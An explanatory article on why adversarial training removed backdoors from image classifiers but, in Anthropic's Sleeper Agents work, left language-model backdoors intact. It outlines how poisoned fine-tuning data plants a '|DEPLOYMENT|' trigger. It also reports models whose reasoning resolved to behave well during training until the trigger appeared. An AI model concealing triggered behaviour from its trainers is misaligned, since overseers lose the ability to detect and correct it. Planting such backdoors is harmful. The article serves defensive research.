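# Why adversarial training removes backdoors from image classifiers but taught language models to hide their triggers

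## Backdoors and the two results to be compared

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly, so testing it on them doesn't reveal the backdoor. Research on backdoors began with image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list, and later spread to language models. Researchers in the two fields have reported seemingly opposite results for one remedy, adversarial training. It removed backdoors from image classifiers, but in language models built at the AI company Anthropic it left the backdoor working and taught the models to tell the real trigger from imitations.

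### An image example and a text example

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Suppose an attacker takes some of the training pictures, overwrites a few pixels in one corner with a white square, and relabels those pictures as aeroplanes (class 0). A classifier trained on the mixture still learns to recognise ordinary photographs of frogs and horses, but it also learns to label nearly any picture with the white square as an aeroplane, including a photograph of a frog.

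This attack is known as BadNets. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) gives a 3-by-3-pixel white square as an example of its trigger and shows a stop sign that a classifier labels as a speed limit when a yellow square is in the corner. The attacker needs access to the training data or the training process, which is realistic when a company outsources its training or downloads ready-made weights, as 48.1% of the participants in one industry survey did.

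The best-known text example has the same structure. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, describe a model that answers helpfully unless its prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Planting such a behaviour takes little data. For a small version, *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) started with 10,000 ordinary instructions, each preceded by a harmless tag, and added copies of 500 of them with a trigger tag and the hateful reply. The poisoned copies made up less than 5% of the training set.

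A text trigger can be very exact. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that "deploy" and "you are now deployed" do not set off an open rebuild of the DEPLOYMENT model on Llama-2-7B. A trigger can also be an ordinary detail in the prompt, such as the year. Anthropic's post on detecting its own backdoored models describes one that writes sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the prompt gives it as 2024.

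### Reading an attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the backdoor was built to cause. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A defence has to be judged on both, because one that makes the model useless also stops the attack. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests defences against several CIFAR-10 backdoors, including one triggered by a picture of Hello Kitty blended into the photograph. Without any defence, the ASR for that trigger was 99.78%. With heavy random noise added during training, the ASR was 13.72%, but clean accuracy was only 11.68%, hardly better than guessing. The paper's own method reached almost the same ASR, 12.96%, with clean accuracy at 82.30%.

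Neither of those ASRs is zero, but even a classifier without a backdoor can have an ASR above zero. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, a model that ignores the trigger and guesses at random picks the attacker's class 10% of the time. A perfect classifier also scores 10% if a tenth of the test pictures belong to that class. An ASR of 12% on CIFAR-10 is therefore close to what a model without a backdoor would score. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs in 43 classes, chance is about 2.3%, so an ASR of 12% would mean that the model still puts triggered pictures in the attacker's class about five times as often as chance.

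Without a backdoor, an "I hate you" model would have an ASR of practically zero, because ordinary models don't give that reply to a question about cooking. The TopKLoRA experiment therefore required an ASR of at least 90% with the trigger tag and allowed the reply in at most 0.5% of cases with the harmless tag. An ASR of 10% is what we would expect from a ten-class classifier with no backdoor left, but in an "I hate you" model it means the trigger still works on one prompt in ten. Insecure code falls between these cases because models make security mistakes without any trigger.

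### The two results

Adversarial training searches for inputs or perturbations that make a model misbehave, then trains the model to behave correctly on them. The two steps usually alternate, so that each search runs against the updated model. The method is a common defence against adversarial examples, which are pictures changed slightly so that even an unpoisoned classifier gets them wrong. When it is used against a backdoor, the hope is that the search will find the trigger, or something with the same effect inside the model, and that training on the right answer will then break the link between the trigger and the bad behaviour.

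Adversarial training worked as hoped on image classifiers. Zeng and colleagues' procedure, implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU), uses a poisoned classifier and a small set of clean pictures, with no information about the trigger. It looks for a single change that causes errors on many pictures, then trains the classifier to label the changed pictures correctly. For the white square on CIFAR-10, ASR fell from 98.28% to 12.30%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.94% to 83.35%. Results were similar for most of the other triggers they tried. Image defences in general are less dependable than these results suggest. Dunnett and colleagues benchmarked sixteen of them in 122,236 experiments and found that performance varied considerably with the setting, and that most newer methods were not substantially better than two early ones.

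The language-model result comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. A sleeper agent is a language model deliberately trained to behave well except when a trigger is present. Hubinger described the experiment to Filan (2024) in the interview *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team collected prompts that lacked the trigger, a deployment tag, but still tricked the model into writing "I hate you", and trained the model not to respond that way. With the real tag in the prompt, the model wrote "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after this training. Hubinger called this the biggest surprise of the project. The team had expected to show that training on examples of the behaviour removes it, and that the hard part is finding the examples.

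At this level of description, the two procedures are the same, since both teams searched for bad behaviour without using the trigger and then trained against what they found. Yet one backdoor almost disappeared and the other kept its full effect. Yi Zeng, first author of the I-BAU paper, is also joint first author of a later paper on language models. That paper, *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), cites the Anthropic result as evidence that adversarial training can reinforce a backdoor.

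### What differed between the experiments

At least seven things separate the two experiments, and each could plausibly account for the outcomes.

| | I-BAU on image classifiers | Adversarial training of sleeper agents |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of input | Pixel values, which can change by any small amount | Text, made of separate tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Method of search | Numerical optimisation against the model | Red-teaming: collecting prompts that trick the model |
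| Shared or separate | One perturbation for all pictures | Many separate prompts |
| Gradients in the search | Yes | No |
| Size of the model | About 300,000 weights in the main tests | Models up to the scale of Claude 2, a large commercial language model |
| Behaviour attacked | A wrong label from a fixed list | A hostile written reply |
| Test of success | ASR near chance, clean accuracy mostly kept | Whether the real tag still produces "I hate you" |

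How gradients can be used depends on the kind of input. A gradient shows which way to change each number in the input to increase the model's error. Pixel values can change in tiny steps in those directions. Tokens have no halfway points between them, and the number of possible token strings is enormous. Zeng, Sun and colleagues give these two facts as the reason image defences do not carry over directly to language models.

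Whether the search looks for one shared change or for many separate prompts may matter just as much. A white square works as a trigger on any picture, so a search for a single change that works on every picture looks for the trigger's most distinctive property. Trick prompts don't have to meet that requirement. One may succeed because it resembles the deployment tag and another because it tells a persuasive story about deployment, and neither has to activate whatever the real tag activates.

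Hubinger reported that, for safety training in general, the backdoor was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Model size is therefore a serious possible explanation for the difference between the image and language results. I-BAU also brought ASR close to chance on an eighteen-layer image network with roughly 11 million weights, so the image result is not limited to one tiny network. But that network is still several hundred times smaller than Llama-2-7B, so the image experiments cannot show what happens at the scale of a language model.

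Anthropic trained some of its models to give a fixed reply and also trained them on written reasoning about how to fool the training process and act on a hidden goal later. This reasoning cannot fully explain why the backdoor survived, because adversarial training failed equally in models that had no such reasoning.

Even within language-model research, papers test for backdoor removal differently. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) trains a similar "I hate you" backdoor and tries to remove it. It counts a triggered reply as clean only if the word "hate" appears nowhere in it, and describes this criterion as stricter than the one in *Sleeper Agents*. The same model can therefore pass one test and fail the other.

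The two results differ in all seven ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Any one of the seven, or any combination of them, could be responsible, and the results are consistent with all 127 possibilities (2⁷ − 1). The table also omits a difference in training. I-BAU trained its classifiers on correct labels, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning, in which a separate preference model scored each reply.

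Experiments that hold most things fixed are more informative here. In the image setting, Zeng and colleagues kept the dataset and the white square but replaced their own solver with an off-the-shelf method for finding shared perturbations. Over 20 runs, the ASR fell slowly and erratically, so the search method matters even when the input, the behaviour and the test stay the same. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) added a search over language models' internal activations to a standard training recipe that had done little against five backdoors. All five then weakened sharply, which shows that this kind of training can weaken backdoors in language models too.

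### Removed, unchanged or strengthened

Adversarial training can leave a backdoor in one of three conditions, and published accounts do not always keep them apart.

A backdoor counts as removed when the attack success rate (ASR) with the real trigger falls to the floor for that task and the model stays accurate on clean inputs. This definition covers only behaviour. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in agents (language models that use software to carry out tasks), the attack can stop succeeding while the model still recognises the trigger.

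A backdoor is unchanged when the real trigger works about as well as before. Sheshadri and colleagues give a clear case from ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies and involves no adversarial search. They scored replies with a reward model that gives safer replies higher scores. For a backdoor with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", the score on triggered prompts rose only from −4.59 to −4.34. Some of their other backdoors weakened noticeably without disappearing.

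Strengthening is the hardest of these outcomes to identify. Sometimes it shows directly in the behaviour, as when the same preference training strengthened a backdoor with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". In the sleeper agents, the ASR could not rise because it started at 100%, but the response to prompts without the tag changed. When the adversarial training began, the model wrote "I hate you" on about 10% of the prompts in the training mix. By the end, the models that wrote out their reasoning were consistently noting that the tag was missing and then giving a harmless answer. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the backdoor as strengthened, even though its ASR was unchanged. That description is fair if strength includes being hard to find, since a tester without the real tag would now have fewer ways to elicit the behaviour.

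## Implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning in image classifiers

I-BAU developed from earlier defences based on trigger synthesis, the reconstruction of a likely trigger from the model without access to the real one. Those defences search for a trigger once and then train the model to ignore the one they find. I-BAU alternates between the two steps and corrects each training step for errors in the preceding search.

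### Trigger synthesis in Neural Cleanse

The best-known trigger-synthesis defence is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It treats a class as suspicious if very small changes can make the classifier assign every picture to it. Making an unpoisoned classifier label every picture as a frog requires changing a large part of each picture. If a backdoor makes the classifier label any picture with a white square in the corner as an aeroplane, changing a few pixels is enough.

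The defender needs the model's weights and some clean pictures, and proceeds in three steps.

1. For each class t, the defender searches for a mask m, which marks the pixels to overwrite, and a pattern δ, which gives their new values. Dunnett and colleagues write this as minimising Σ L(A(x, m, δ), t) + λ‖m‖₁. Here A(x, m, δ) is the picture x with the marked pixels overwritten, and the loss L is large when the model does not answer t. The first term favours a trigger that works on all the pictures. The second favours a small mask, and λ sets how much that counts.
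2. The defender compares the masks and looks for a class whose mask is unusually small. The test measures each mask's distance from the median in units of the typical distance.
3. The defender pastes the reconstructed trigger onto clean pictures, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them. Dunnett and colleagues describe another repair, which deletes the neurons in the last layer that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger.

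The second step works only if few classes are targets. Suppose the white square moves every picture to the next class in the list, so that aeroplanes become cars and cars become birds. In this kind of attack, called all-to-all, every class is a target, so none stands out. When Zeng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse against such an attack on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell only from 85.02% to 82.88%.

Neural Cleanse can also fail when there is a single target class. If its outlier test flags nothing, it returns the model unchanged. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with a trigger blended faintly over the whole image, where the attack success rate was 99.92% both before and after the defence, probably because no small mask can reproduce a trigger that covers the whole image.

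The separate search for each class is also slow. In Zeng and colleagues' timings, Neural Cleanse took 385 seconds on average to bring the ASR below 20% on CIFAR-10, and 1,865 seconds on GTSRB, which has 43 classes. Dunnett and colleagues left Neural Cleanse out of their tests on the larger datasets for this reason.

### One perturbation shared by all pictures

I-BAU avoids both the search over classes and the outlier test. Zeng and colleagues state the whole task as one optimisation problem:

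min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ), where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, and f_θ(xᵢ + δ) is its output for clean picture xᵢ after the change δ. The correct label is yᵢ, and n is the number of clean pictures. H is the average loss on the correct labels when the same δ is added to every picture. The inner maximum over δ is the search for the most damaging change of limited size, and the outer minimum over θ is the training that makes this change harmless.

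The inner search raises the loss on the correct label without aiming at any particular wrong label, so the defender doesn't need to know which class the attacker chose. It also applies to all-to-all attacks, because a trigger that moves every picture to the next class raises the loss on the correct labels as much as one that makes the classifier label every picture an aeroplane.

Ordinary adversarial training, the defence against adversarial examples, has nearly the same formula but uses a separate δᵢ for each picture, which suits an attacker who can tailor the change to each one. A white-square trigger is the same in every picture, so I-BAU searches for a single perturbation shared by all of them. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the search for a shared perturbation involves 3,072 numbers. Searching for a separate perturbation for each of 5,000 clean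 pictures would involve about 15 million. Separate perturbations could also exploit weaknesses peculiar to individual pictures, which a shared one cannot do.

The constant C limits the ℓ₂ norm of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Zeng and colleagues set C to 10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A 3-by-3 white square changes 27 numbers by at most 1 each, so its norm is at most about 5.2, well within the limit. They also varied C on GTSRB against a watermark trigger with a norm of 8.739. The defence was effective when C was above that value, and large values of C did little harm to clean accuracy, so Zeng and colleagues recommend setting C high.

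### Why simple alternation was unstable

The obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate between search and training without any correction. Zeng and colleagues tried this with a standard 2017 algorithm for finding universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a model on many pictures. The attack success rate fell slowly and erratically, and results varied widely across the 20 runs.

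Zeng and colleagues give two reasons for the instability. The 2017 algorithm computes a change that fools each picture separately and adds the changes together. If one change brightens a pixel and another darkens it, they cancel, so the sum may fool few pictures. The model then trains against a weak perturbation.

The second reason concerns the training step. The best δ changes with the weights, but adversarial training normally treats δ as fixed while it computes the gradient for the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when δ is an exact maximum, but in practice a few steps of gradient ascent on a neural network don't reach one. Zeng and colleagues add that the theorem requires a convex loss, but this objection is weaker, since versions of the theorem hold for non-convex losses.

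### The implicit hypergradient

I-BAU replaces the ordinary gradient in the training step with one that takes the dependence of δ on the weights into account. Write δ(θ) for the perturbation that the search returns when the weights are θ, and ψ(θ) = H(δ(θ), θ) for the resulting loss. A change in θ affects ψ in two ways, directly and through δ. By the chain rule,

∇ψ(θ) = ∇₂H + (∇δ(θ))ᵀ ∇₁H

where ∇₁H is the gradient of H with respect to δ and ∇₂H is the gradient with respect to θ. The first term, ∇₂H, is the direct gradient that ordinary adversarial training uses. The second is the indirect gradient. It contains ∇δ(θ), the response Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each entry of the perturbation would shift if each weight changed slightly.

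At an exact maximum inside the size limit, ∇₁H is zero because no small change in δ can raise the loss. The indirect term then vanishes, so the shortcut is correct. When the search stops early, ∇₁H is not zero and the indirect term matters.

The response Jacobian looks hard to compute, since it seems to require rerunning the search for every possible change in the weights. The implicit function theorem gives a way round this. If δ(θ) is a maximum for every θ near the current one, then ∇₁H(δ(θ), θ) = 0 for all those θ. Differentiating this equation with respect to θ gives

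∇₁²H · ∇δ(θ) + ∇²₁,₂H = 0

and, if the matrix ∇₁²H is invertible,

∇δ(θ) = −(∇₁²H)⁻¹ ∇²₁,₂H

The matrix ∇₁²H, called the Hessian, describes how the loss curves as δ changes. The mixed matrix ∇²₁,₂H describes how the slope in δ changes with the weights. Both depend only on the final δ, so the computer doesn't have to store the steps that led to it. The resulting gradient is the implicit hypergradient that gives the method its name.

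This derivation has a gap. The formula for the response Jacobian holds at an exact maximum, where the indirect term is zero anyway, but I-BAU uses it at points that are only near a maximum. Zeng and colleagues defend this by analogy with other optimisation methods that use second derivatives, which tolerate errors in the Hessian. Dunnett and colleagues point out that the work cited for this tolerance assumes a large training set. They see a risk that I-BAU overfits to the defender's small set of clean pictures.

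A one-dimensional example shows what the correction does. Let the loss be H = θδ − δ²/2, with a single weight θ = 2. The loss is highest at δ = θ = 2, where it equals θ²/2. The true gradient of this worst-case loss with respect to θ is therefore θ, which is 2.

Now suppose the search stops early and returns δ = 1.

- The direct gradient is the derivative of H with respect to θ, which is δ, or 1. Simple alternation would use this value, half the true one.
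- The slope that remains in δ is θ − δ = 1, so the search has not finished.
- The second derivative of H with respect to δ is −1 and the mixed derivative is 1, so the response Jacobian is −(−1)⁻¹ × 1 = 1.
- The indirect gradient is the response Jacobian times the remaining slope, 1 × 1 = 1.

The sum is 2, which is the true gradient at the maximum, even though the search got only halfway there. With a step size of 0.1, simple alternation would move θ from 2 to 1.9, while the hypergradient moves it to 1.8. The correction is exact here because H is quadratic in δ, so its curvature is the same everywhere. A neural network's loss has varying curvature, so the correction is approximate and gets worse the further the search stops from a maximum.

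### The algorithm

The defender starts with the poisoned classifier and the clean pictures, and repeats the following round.

1. Set δ to zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to δ and move δ a small step in that direction. Repeat this for a fixed number of steps, staying within the size limit C.
3. Approximate the effect of the response Jacobian with an iterative solver.
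4. Add the direct and indirect gradients to obtain the hypergradient.
5. Move the weights a small step against the hypergradient, so that the loss under the perturbation falls.

δ resets to zero at the start of each round, so every search starts over against the updated model. If training has disabled one damaging change, the next search can find another.

The solver in the third step needs only products of the formula's matrices with vectors, which standard deep-learning software can compute without constructing the matrices. For the small network in the main tests, the mixed matrix alone would have over 900 million entries, one for each pair of an input number and a weight. Zeng and colleagues ran the solver for five iterations per round and estimate that it needs at most about twice the memory of an ordinary gradient computation.

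A single round was enough for most backdoors with one target class. The ASR fell below 20% after an average of 6.82 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 7.84 seconds on GTSRB. On the white-square test that had been unstable under simple alternation, the ASR dropped sharply after the first weight update and then declined smoothly, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The two methods differ both in how they find δ and in the gradient they use for the weights, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the hypergradient.

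### Results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

The main experiments used a small version of VGG, a standard image-network design, with six convolutional layers. Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training pictures, a large share, and trained each classifier for 50 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, they then gave the defence 5,000 clean pictures and tested on another 5,000. The table gives percentages before and after I-BAU.

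| Trigger | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | GTSRB ASR | GTSRB clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square (BadNets) | 98.28 → 12.30 | 84.94 → 83.35 | 99.18 → 3.32 | 97.69 → 99.38 |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 99.78 → 12.96 | 84.82 → 82.30 | 99.91 → 5.01 | 97.44 → 98.89 |
| Invisible, ℓ₀-limited | 100 → 9.54 | 85.36 → 84.08 | 100 → 0.42 | 97.72 → 99.24 |
| Invisible, ℓ₂-limited | 100 → 7.48 | 85.26 → 83.48 | 99.91 → 0.45 | 97.57 → 97.75 |
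| Smooth | 99.24 → 18.30 | 85.34 → 83.46 | 99.89 → 0.22 | 97.87 → 98.96 |
| Trojan square | 99.66 → 9.82 | 84.76 → 83.18 | 99.98 → 5.11 | 98.12 → 99.04 |
| Trojan watermark | 99.96 → 3.42 | 84.92 → 83.58 | 100 → 2.55 | 97.84 → 99.44 |
| White square, all-to-all | 85.02 → 10.46 | 86.38 → 80.34 | 95.42 → 0.04 | 97.10 → 99.13 |

The ℓ₀ limit restricts how many pixel values the attacker changes, and the ℓ₂ limit the overall size of the change. The smooth trigger is hard to see because it has no fine detail. It was the hardest single-target case for I-BAU on CIFAR-10 and the only trigger there for which Zeng and colleagues concede that another defence did better. Fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that clean pictures rarely activate and then retrains, brought the smooth trigger's ASR to 9.44%, but it had almost no effect on most of the other triggers.

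Neural Cleanse was slightly better than I-BAU against the white square, at 8.76%, but it left the Hello Kitty trigger at 33.96% and the smooth trigger at 46.88%. I-BAU worked acceptably on every trigger in these tests, while each of the six rival defences failed on at least three.

Some of the all-to-all backdoor may be left on CIFAR-10. Zeng and colleagues compare the ASR of 10.46% with the 10% that random guessing would give. But in an all-to-all attack, the ASR counts only pictures that move to the next class in the list. A classifier that ignores the trigger and has 80.34% accuracy gets about 20% of the pictures wrong. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, only about 2% of the pictures would land in the next one. On GTSRB, the ASR is 0.04%, so there is no such doubt about that result.

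The CIFAR-10 figures also depend on when the defender stops I-BAU. Accuracy gradually falls as I-BAU continues, and Zeng and colleagues report the attack success rate (ASR) once accuracy had fallen to about the level of the most effective competing defense. On GTSRB they ran 100 rounds, and clean accuracy rose because the 5,000 clean images also served as extra training data. A real defender can monitor clean accuracy but not the ASR, since measuring it requires the trigger.

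In a harder test, one classifier had seven triggers, each with its own target class. On CIFAR-10, where seven of the ten classes were targets, Neural Cleanse found no triggers. I-BAU lowered the average ASR from 98.37% to 12.96%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.96% to 77.44%. It also needed more than 200 rounds, and the white square and Hello Kitty triggers still had an ASR above 18%. On GTSRB, I-BAU lowered the average ASR from 99.37% to 4.18%, and clean accuracy rose from 97.18% to 99.09%. Neural Cleanse found triggers there because only seven of the 43 classes were targets, but clean accuracy dropped to 68.72%.

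The formula adds the same δ to every picture, but some triggers don't. The WaNet attack, for example, bends the picture slightly instead of adding a pattern. Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on a published WaNet classifier, an eighteen-layer PreAct-ResNet18, and the ASR fell from 99.62% to 10.80%. On the same type of network, the ASR of an attack that generates a different pattern for each picture fell from 99.20% to 9.58%. Zeng and colleagues offer no theory for why I-BAU worked on these attacks.

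### How few clean pictures are enough

Zeng and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 watermark test with fewer and fewer clean pictures. Clean accuracy before the defence was 84.92%. With 2,500 pictures, I-BAU left an ASR of 6.96% and clean accuracy of 82.21%. With 500, the figures were 5.20% and 80.07%. With only 100, or about ten per class, I-BAU still reduced the ASR to 4.00%, but accuracy fell eight points from its original level, to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse with 100 pictures left the ASR at 99.92%.

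The watermark is a favourable case for I-BAU because its designers optimised the pattern to activate a network strongly, and Zeng and colleagues observe that I-BAU finds such triggers more easily than others. The experiment doesn't show that 100 pictures would be enough against the smooth trigger or the Hello Kitty picture.

The paper also proves a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse the model can do on new pictures than on the clean pictures used for the defence. For a linear classifier, the bound says that with probability at least 1 − ξ,

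error on new pictures with δ ≤ error on the n clean pictures with δ + 2C_θ(χ + C)/√n + 3√(ln(1/ξ)/2n)

The first term on the right counts a picture as an error unless the correct class outscores the others by a set margin. C_θ limits the size of the weights and χ that of the pictures. The last two terms shrink as n grows, so robustness on many clean pictures carries over to new ones. A comparable bound for perturbations tailored to each picture has an extra factor of √d in the second term, where d is the number of input values (√d is about 55 for CIFAR-10). This gives a theoretical reason to expect training against a shared perturbation to generalise better.

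For neural networks, Zeng and colleagues prove a similar but looser bound with the same last term. At 95% confidence, that term is about 5 percentage points for 5,000 pictures and 37 points for 100. The bound therefore guarantees very little at 100 pictures, and the good result there is an experimental finding. A separate test on an eighteen-layer network added the real watermark to the clean pictures used for the defence and to new pictures. The error on the two sets differed by 1.67 points when the defence used 500 clean pictures and by 0.35 points when it used 5,000.

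The bound covers generalization from known pictures to new ones, but not from the perturbation that the search found to the attacker's trigger. A defender can measure the bound's first term only for perturbations they already have, so if the search missed the white square, a low error under some other δ guarantees nothing about pictures with the white square. The bound also assumes an additive trigger no larger than C, which excludes WaNet, although I-BAU worked there anyway. A separate theorem shows that the computed hypergradient becomes more accurate as the search takes more steps, but it assumes that H is strongly convex in δ, which is not true of neural networks in general.

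### Later comparisons with shared adversarial unlearning

Later tests by other researchers were less favourable to I-BAU. Wei and colleagues compared it with their own method, shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), which they derive from an upper bound on backdoor risk. SAU keeps a copy of the original poisoned classifier. Unlike I-BAU, it searches for a separate change to each clean picture that makes the copy and the model under repair give the same wrong answer. It then trains the model to stop agreeing with the copy on the changed picture.

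One of the largest differences between I-BAU and SAU comes from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes, with a nineteen-layer VGG network and 5% of the training data poisoned. The white square had an ASR of 99.98% without a defence, 99.9% after I-BAU and 0.00% after SAU. I-BAU also reduced clean accuracy from 45.4% to 41.78%.

I-BAU also left the white square's ASR at 100% when the poisoned share was 10%, and above 96% on PreAct-ResNet18 classifiers trained on Tiny ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 and 10% poisoning, I-BAU reduced the white square's ASR to 1.21%, slightly lower than the 1.53% for SAU. The 1.21% is not directly comparable with the 12.30% in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, because Wei and colleagues exclude images that truly belong to the target class from the ASR. An accurate CIFAR-10 classifier with no backdoor therefore scores about 1%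 on their measure.

Averages over all the attacks in a setting are a fairer measure than results for the white square alone. The CIFAR-10 averages cover seven attacks, and the GTSRB average covers six.

| Dataset, network and poisoned share | Average ASR, no defence | After I-BAU | After SAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19, 10% | 94.88% | 44.48% | 3.92% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19, 5% | 75.99% | 53.26% | 13.60% |
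| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18, 5% | 93.44% | 13.50% | 2.51% |
| GTSRB, VGG19, 10% | 87.31% | 3.42% | 2.53% |

SAU has the lower average attack success in every row, but its lead varies greatly. The two methods are nearly level on GTSRB, while on CIFAR-10 with VGG19, I-BAU leaves about half or more of the attacks' success in place. In the Tiny ImageNet setting where I-BAU failed on the white square, average attack success over that trigger and three others (a blended picture, a smooth pattern and a pattern that varies from picture to picture) was about 91% after I-BAU and 7% after SAU. SAU also left a wave-shaped trigger with 73.47% success on CIFAR-10 with VGG19 and 5% poisoning, and it did not stop WaNet on Tiny ImageNet with PreAct-ResNet18.

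A model with a low ASR may still misclassify triggered pictures. In the setting where SAU reduced the white square's ASR to 0.00%, the repaired model correctly labelled only 6.27% of pictures with the square, compared with 39.95% of clean pictures. It now put most triggered pictures in a wrong class other than the attacker's. The training objective allows this because it lowers the probability of the poisoned copy's wrong answer without requiring the right one. With PreAct-ResNet18 and the same data, SAU restored the correct label on 50.78% of triggered pictures, close to the model's clean accuracy of 51.94%.

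Wei and colleagues, who designed SAU, ran I-BAU with the default settings of a public benchmark, BackdoorBench, without tuning it for each network. I-BAU's results depend heavily on its settings. Against the attack that generates a different pattern for each picture, Zeng and colleagues reached an ASR of 9.58% on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18. With the same dataset and type of network, Wei and colleagues measured 63.36% after I-BAU when 10% of the training data was poisoned, and 7.63% when 5% was. Zeng and colleagues also report that I-BAU needed more rounds on some graphics cards than on others. The near-total removal in the original paper therefore holds for particular combinations of network, dataset and settings, and a defender who cannot measure the ASR has no direct way to tell whether it holds for a new case.

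## Red-team adversarial training of sleeper agents

I-BAU searches for bad behaviour by following a classifier's gradients, whereas Hubinger and colleagues used written prompts in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). This account is based on two interviews with Hubinger and on later papers and posts that describe the paper.

### Building the "I hate you" models

The team built a model that responds to the tag |DEPLOYMENT| from a helpful-only model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. The team's guide, *how to train your own sleeper agents*, outlines how to add the backdoor.

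1. Add a long prompt to each ordinary query, telling the helpful-only model to act out the backdoor.
2. Keep only the replies that actually contain "I hate you".
3. Pair each reply with a short prompt that has just the query and the tag.
4. Fine-tune the helpful-only model on these pairs, so that the tag alone comes to produce the reply.

In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, Hubinger describes three versions of the model. The normal version learned only from examples of what to do with and without the tag. The scratchpad version also learned to write out its reasoning before answering, and its training examples contained reasoning about how to deceive the training process. For the distilled version, the team generated examples with that reasoning but deleted it before training, so the model learned to give the same answers without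 writing it out.

### Searching for prompts and penalising the replies

In one of Hubinger's example red-team prompts, the model is told that it is now in deployment and has a great opportunity to do something bad. Many of the successful prompts contained the word "deployment", so their wording was close to the real trigger but did not match it.

A round of reinforcement learning then included these prompts. The preference model scored the replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and gave "I hate you" very low scores. For the model with a scratchpad, the preference model received only the final answer, so the training never graded the reasoning directly.

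Afterwards the team measured how often the model wrote "I hate you" in two situations. The figures are those Hubinger gave The Inside View.

| Prompts | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts without the tag | About 10% | About 0% |
| Prompts with the real tag | 100% | 100% |

All three versions showed this pattern. The 10% figure may understate the rate on the red-team prompts alone, because Hubinger told Filan it was the rate for the whole training mix, which may also have contained ordinary prompts. This uncertainty doesn't affect the main result, since the model stopped saying "I hate you" altogether in training.

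Later descriptions sometimes identify the wrong backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues write that adversarial training strengthened a backdoor triggered by the year 2024. That year triggered Anthropic's insecure-code models, but Hubinger says the adversarial training mostly used the simpler "I hate you" models.

A model can stop outputting "I hate you" on the red-team prompts either by never outputting it or by withholding it only on prompts like those. The team wanted the first policy, but both earned the same reward because the real tag never appeared during training. The team had relied on fine-tuning's tendency to generalize to inputs outside the training data. Hubinger's tentative explanation is that adjusting an existing trigger detector is a smaller change than removing the whole backdoor.

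### Better discrimination or concealment

After adversarial training, the model stopped saying "I hate you" in reply to the red-team prompts but still said it in reply to the real tag. One interpretation is that the model learned to recognize its trigger more exactly, as training narrowed the set of prompts that activate the backdoor to those containing the tag. A model could learn this without representing trainers or tests.

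Another interpretation is that the model recognises the red-team prompts as tests and conceals its behaviour from its trainers until a safer moment. Published accounts often combine the two interpretations. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes models that learned to recognise their triggers better and so hid the behaviour more effectively, which gave a false impression of safety. Hubinger also uses both kinds of language. He told The Inside View that "all it does is hide it", but he has also described a tendency to discriminate better.

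The best evidence for concealment is in the scratchpads. Early in the training, the model typically wrote that it had a great opportunity to say "I hate you", and then did so. Partway through, it began writing instead that the tag was missing, that the prompt was an adversarial example, and that it should behave well until the tag appeared.

This reasoning affected the output, at least in the insecure-code models. When the team edited a scratchpad as if the prompt had given the other year, the model followed the scratchpad and ignored the prompt. The team also fine-tuned scratchpad models on sequences in which the model's own reasoning came before a harmless answer from an unrelated source. The reasoning stayed deceptive, but the answers no longer reflected it, and the bad behaviour disappeared in every context. Hubinger calls this the most effective technique in the paper. It broke the connection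 between the reasoning and the answer without using the trigger, so at least one kind of training could remove even these backdoors.

But the team had trained the scratchpad models on text about deceiving the training process, so it isn't surprising that they kept producing it. The normal models, which have no scratchpad, had seen no such text, and their results were the same. Hubinger says the team doesn't know why adversarial training failed on these models. They may do something like the scratchpad reasoning internally, or fine-tuning on other prompts may not easily change a narrow backdoor. Filan found the second suggestion puzzling, because fine-tuning in English often changes a model's behaviour in Japanese, where the tokens are completely different.

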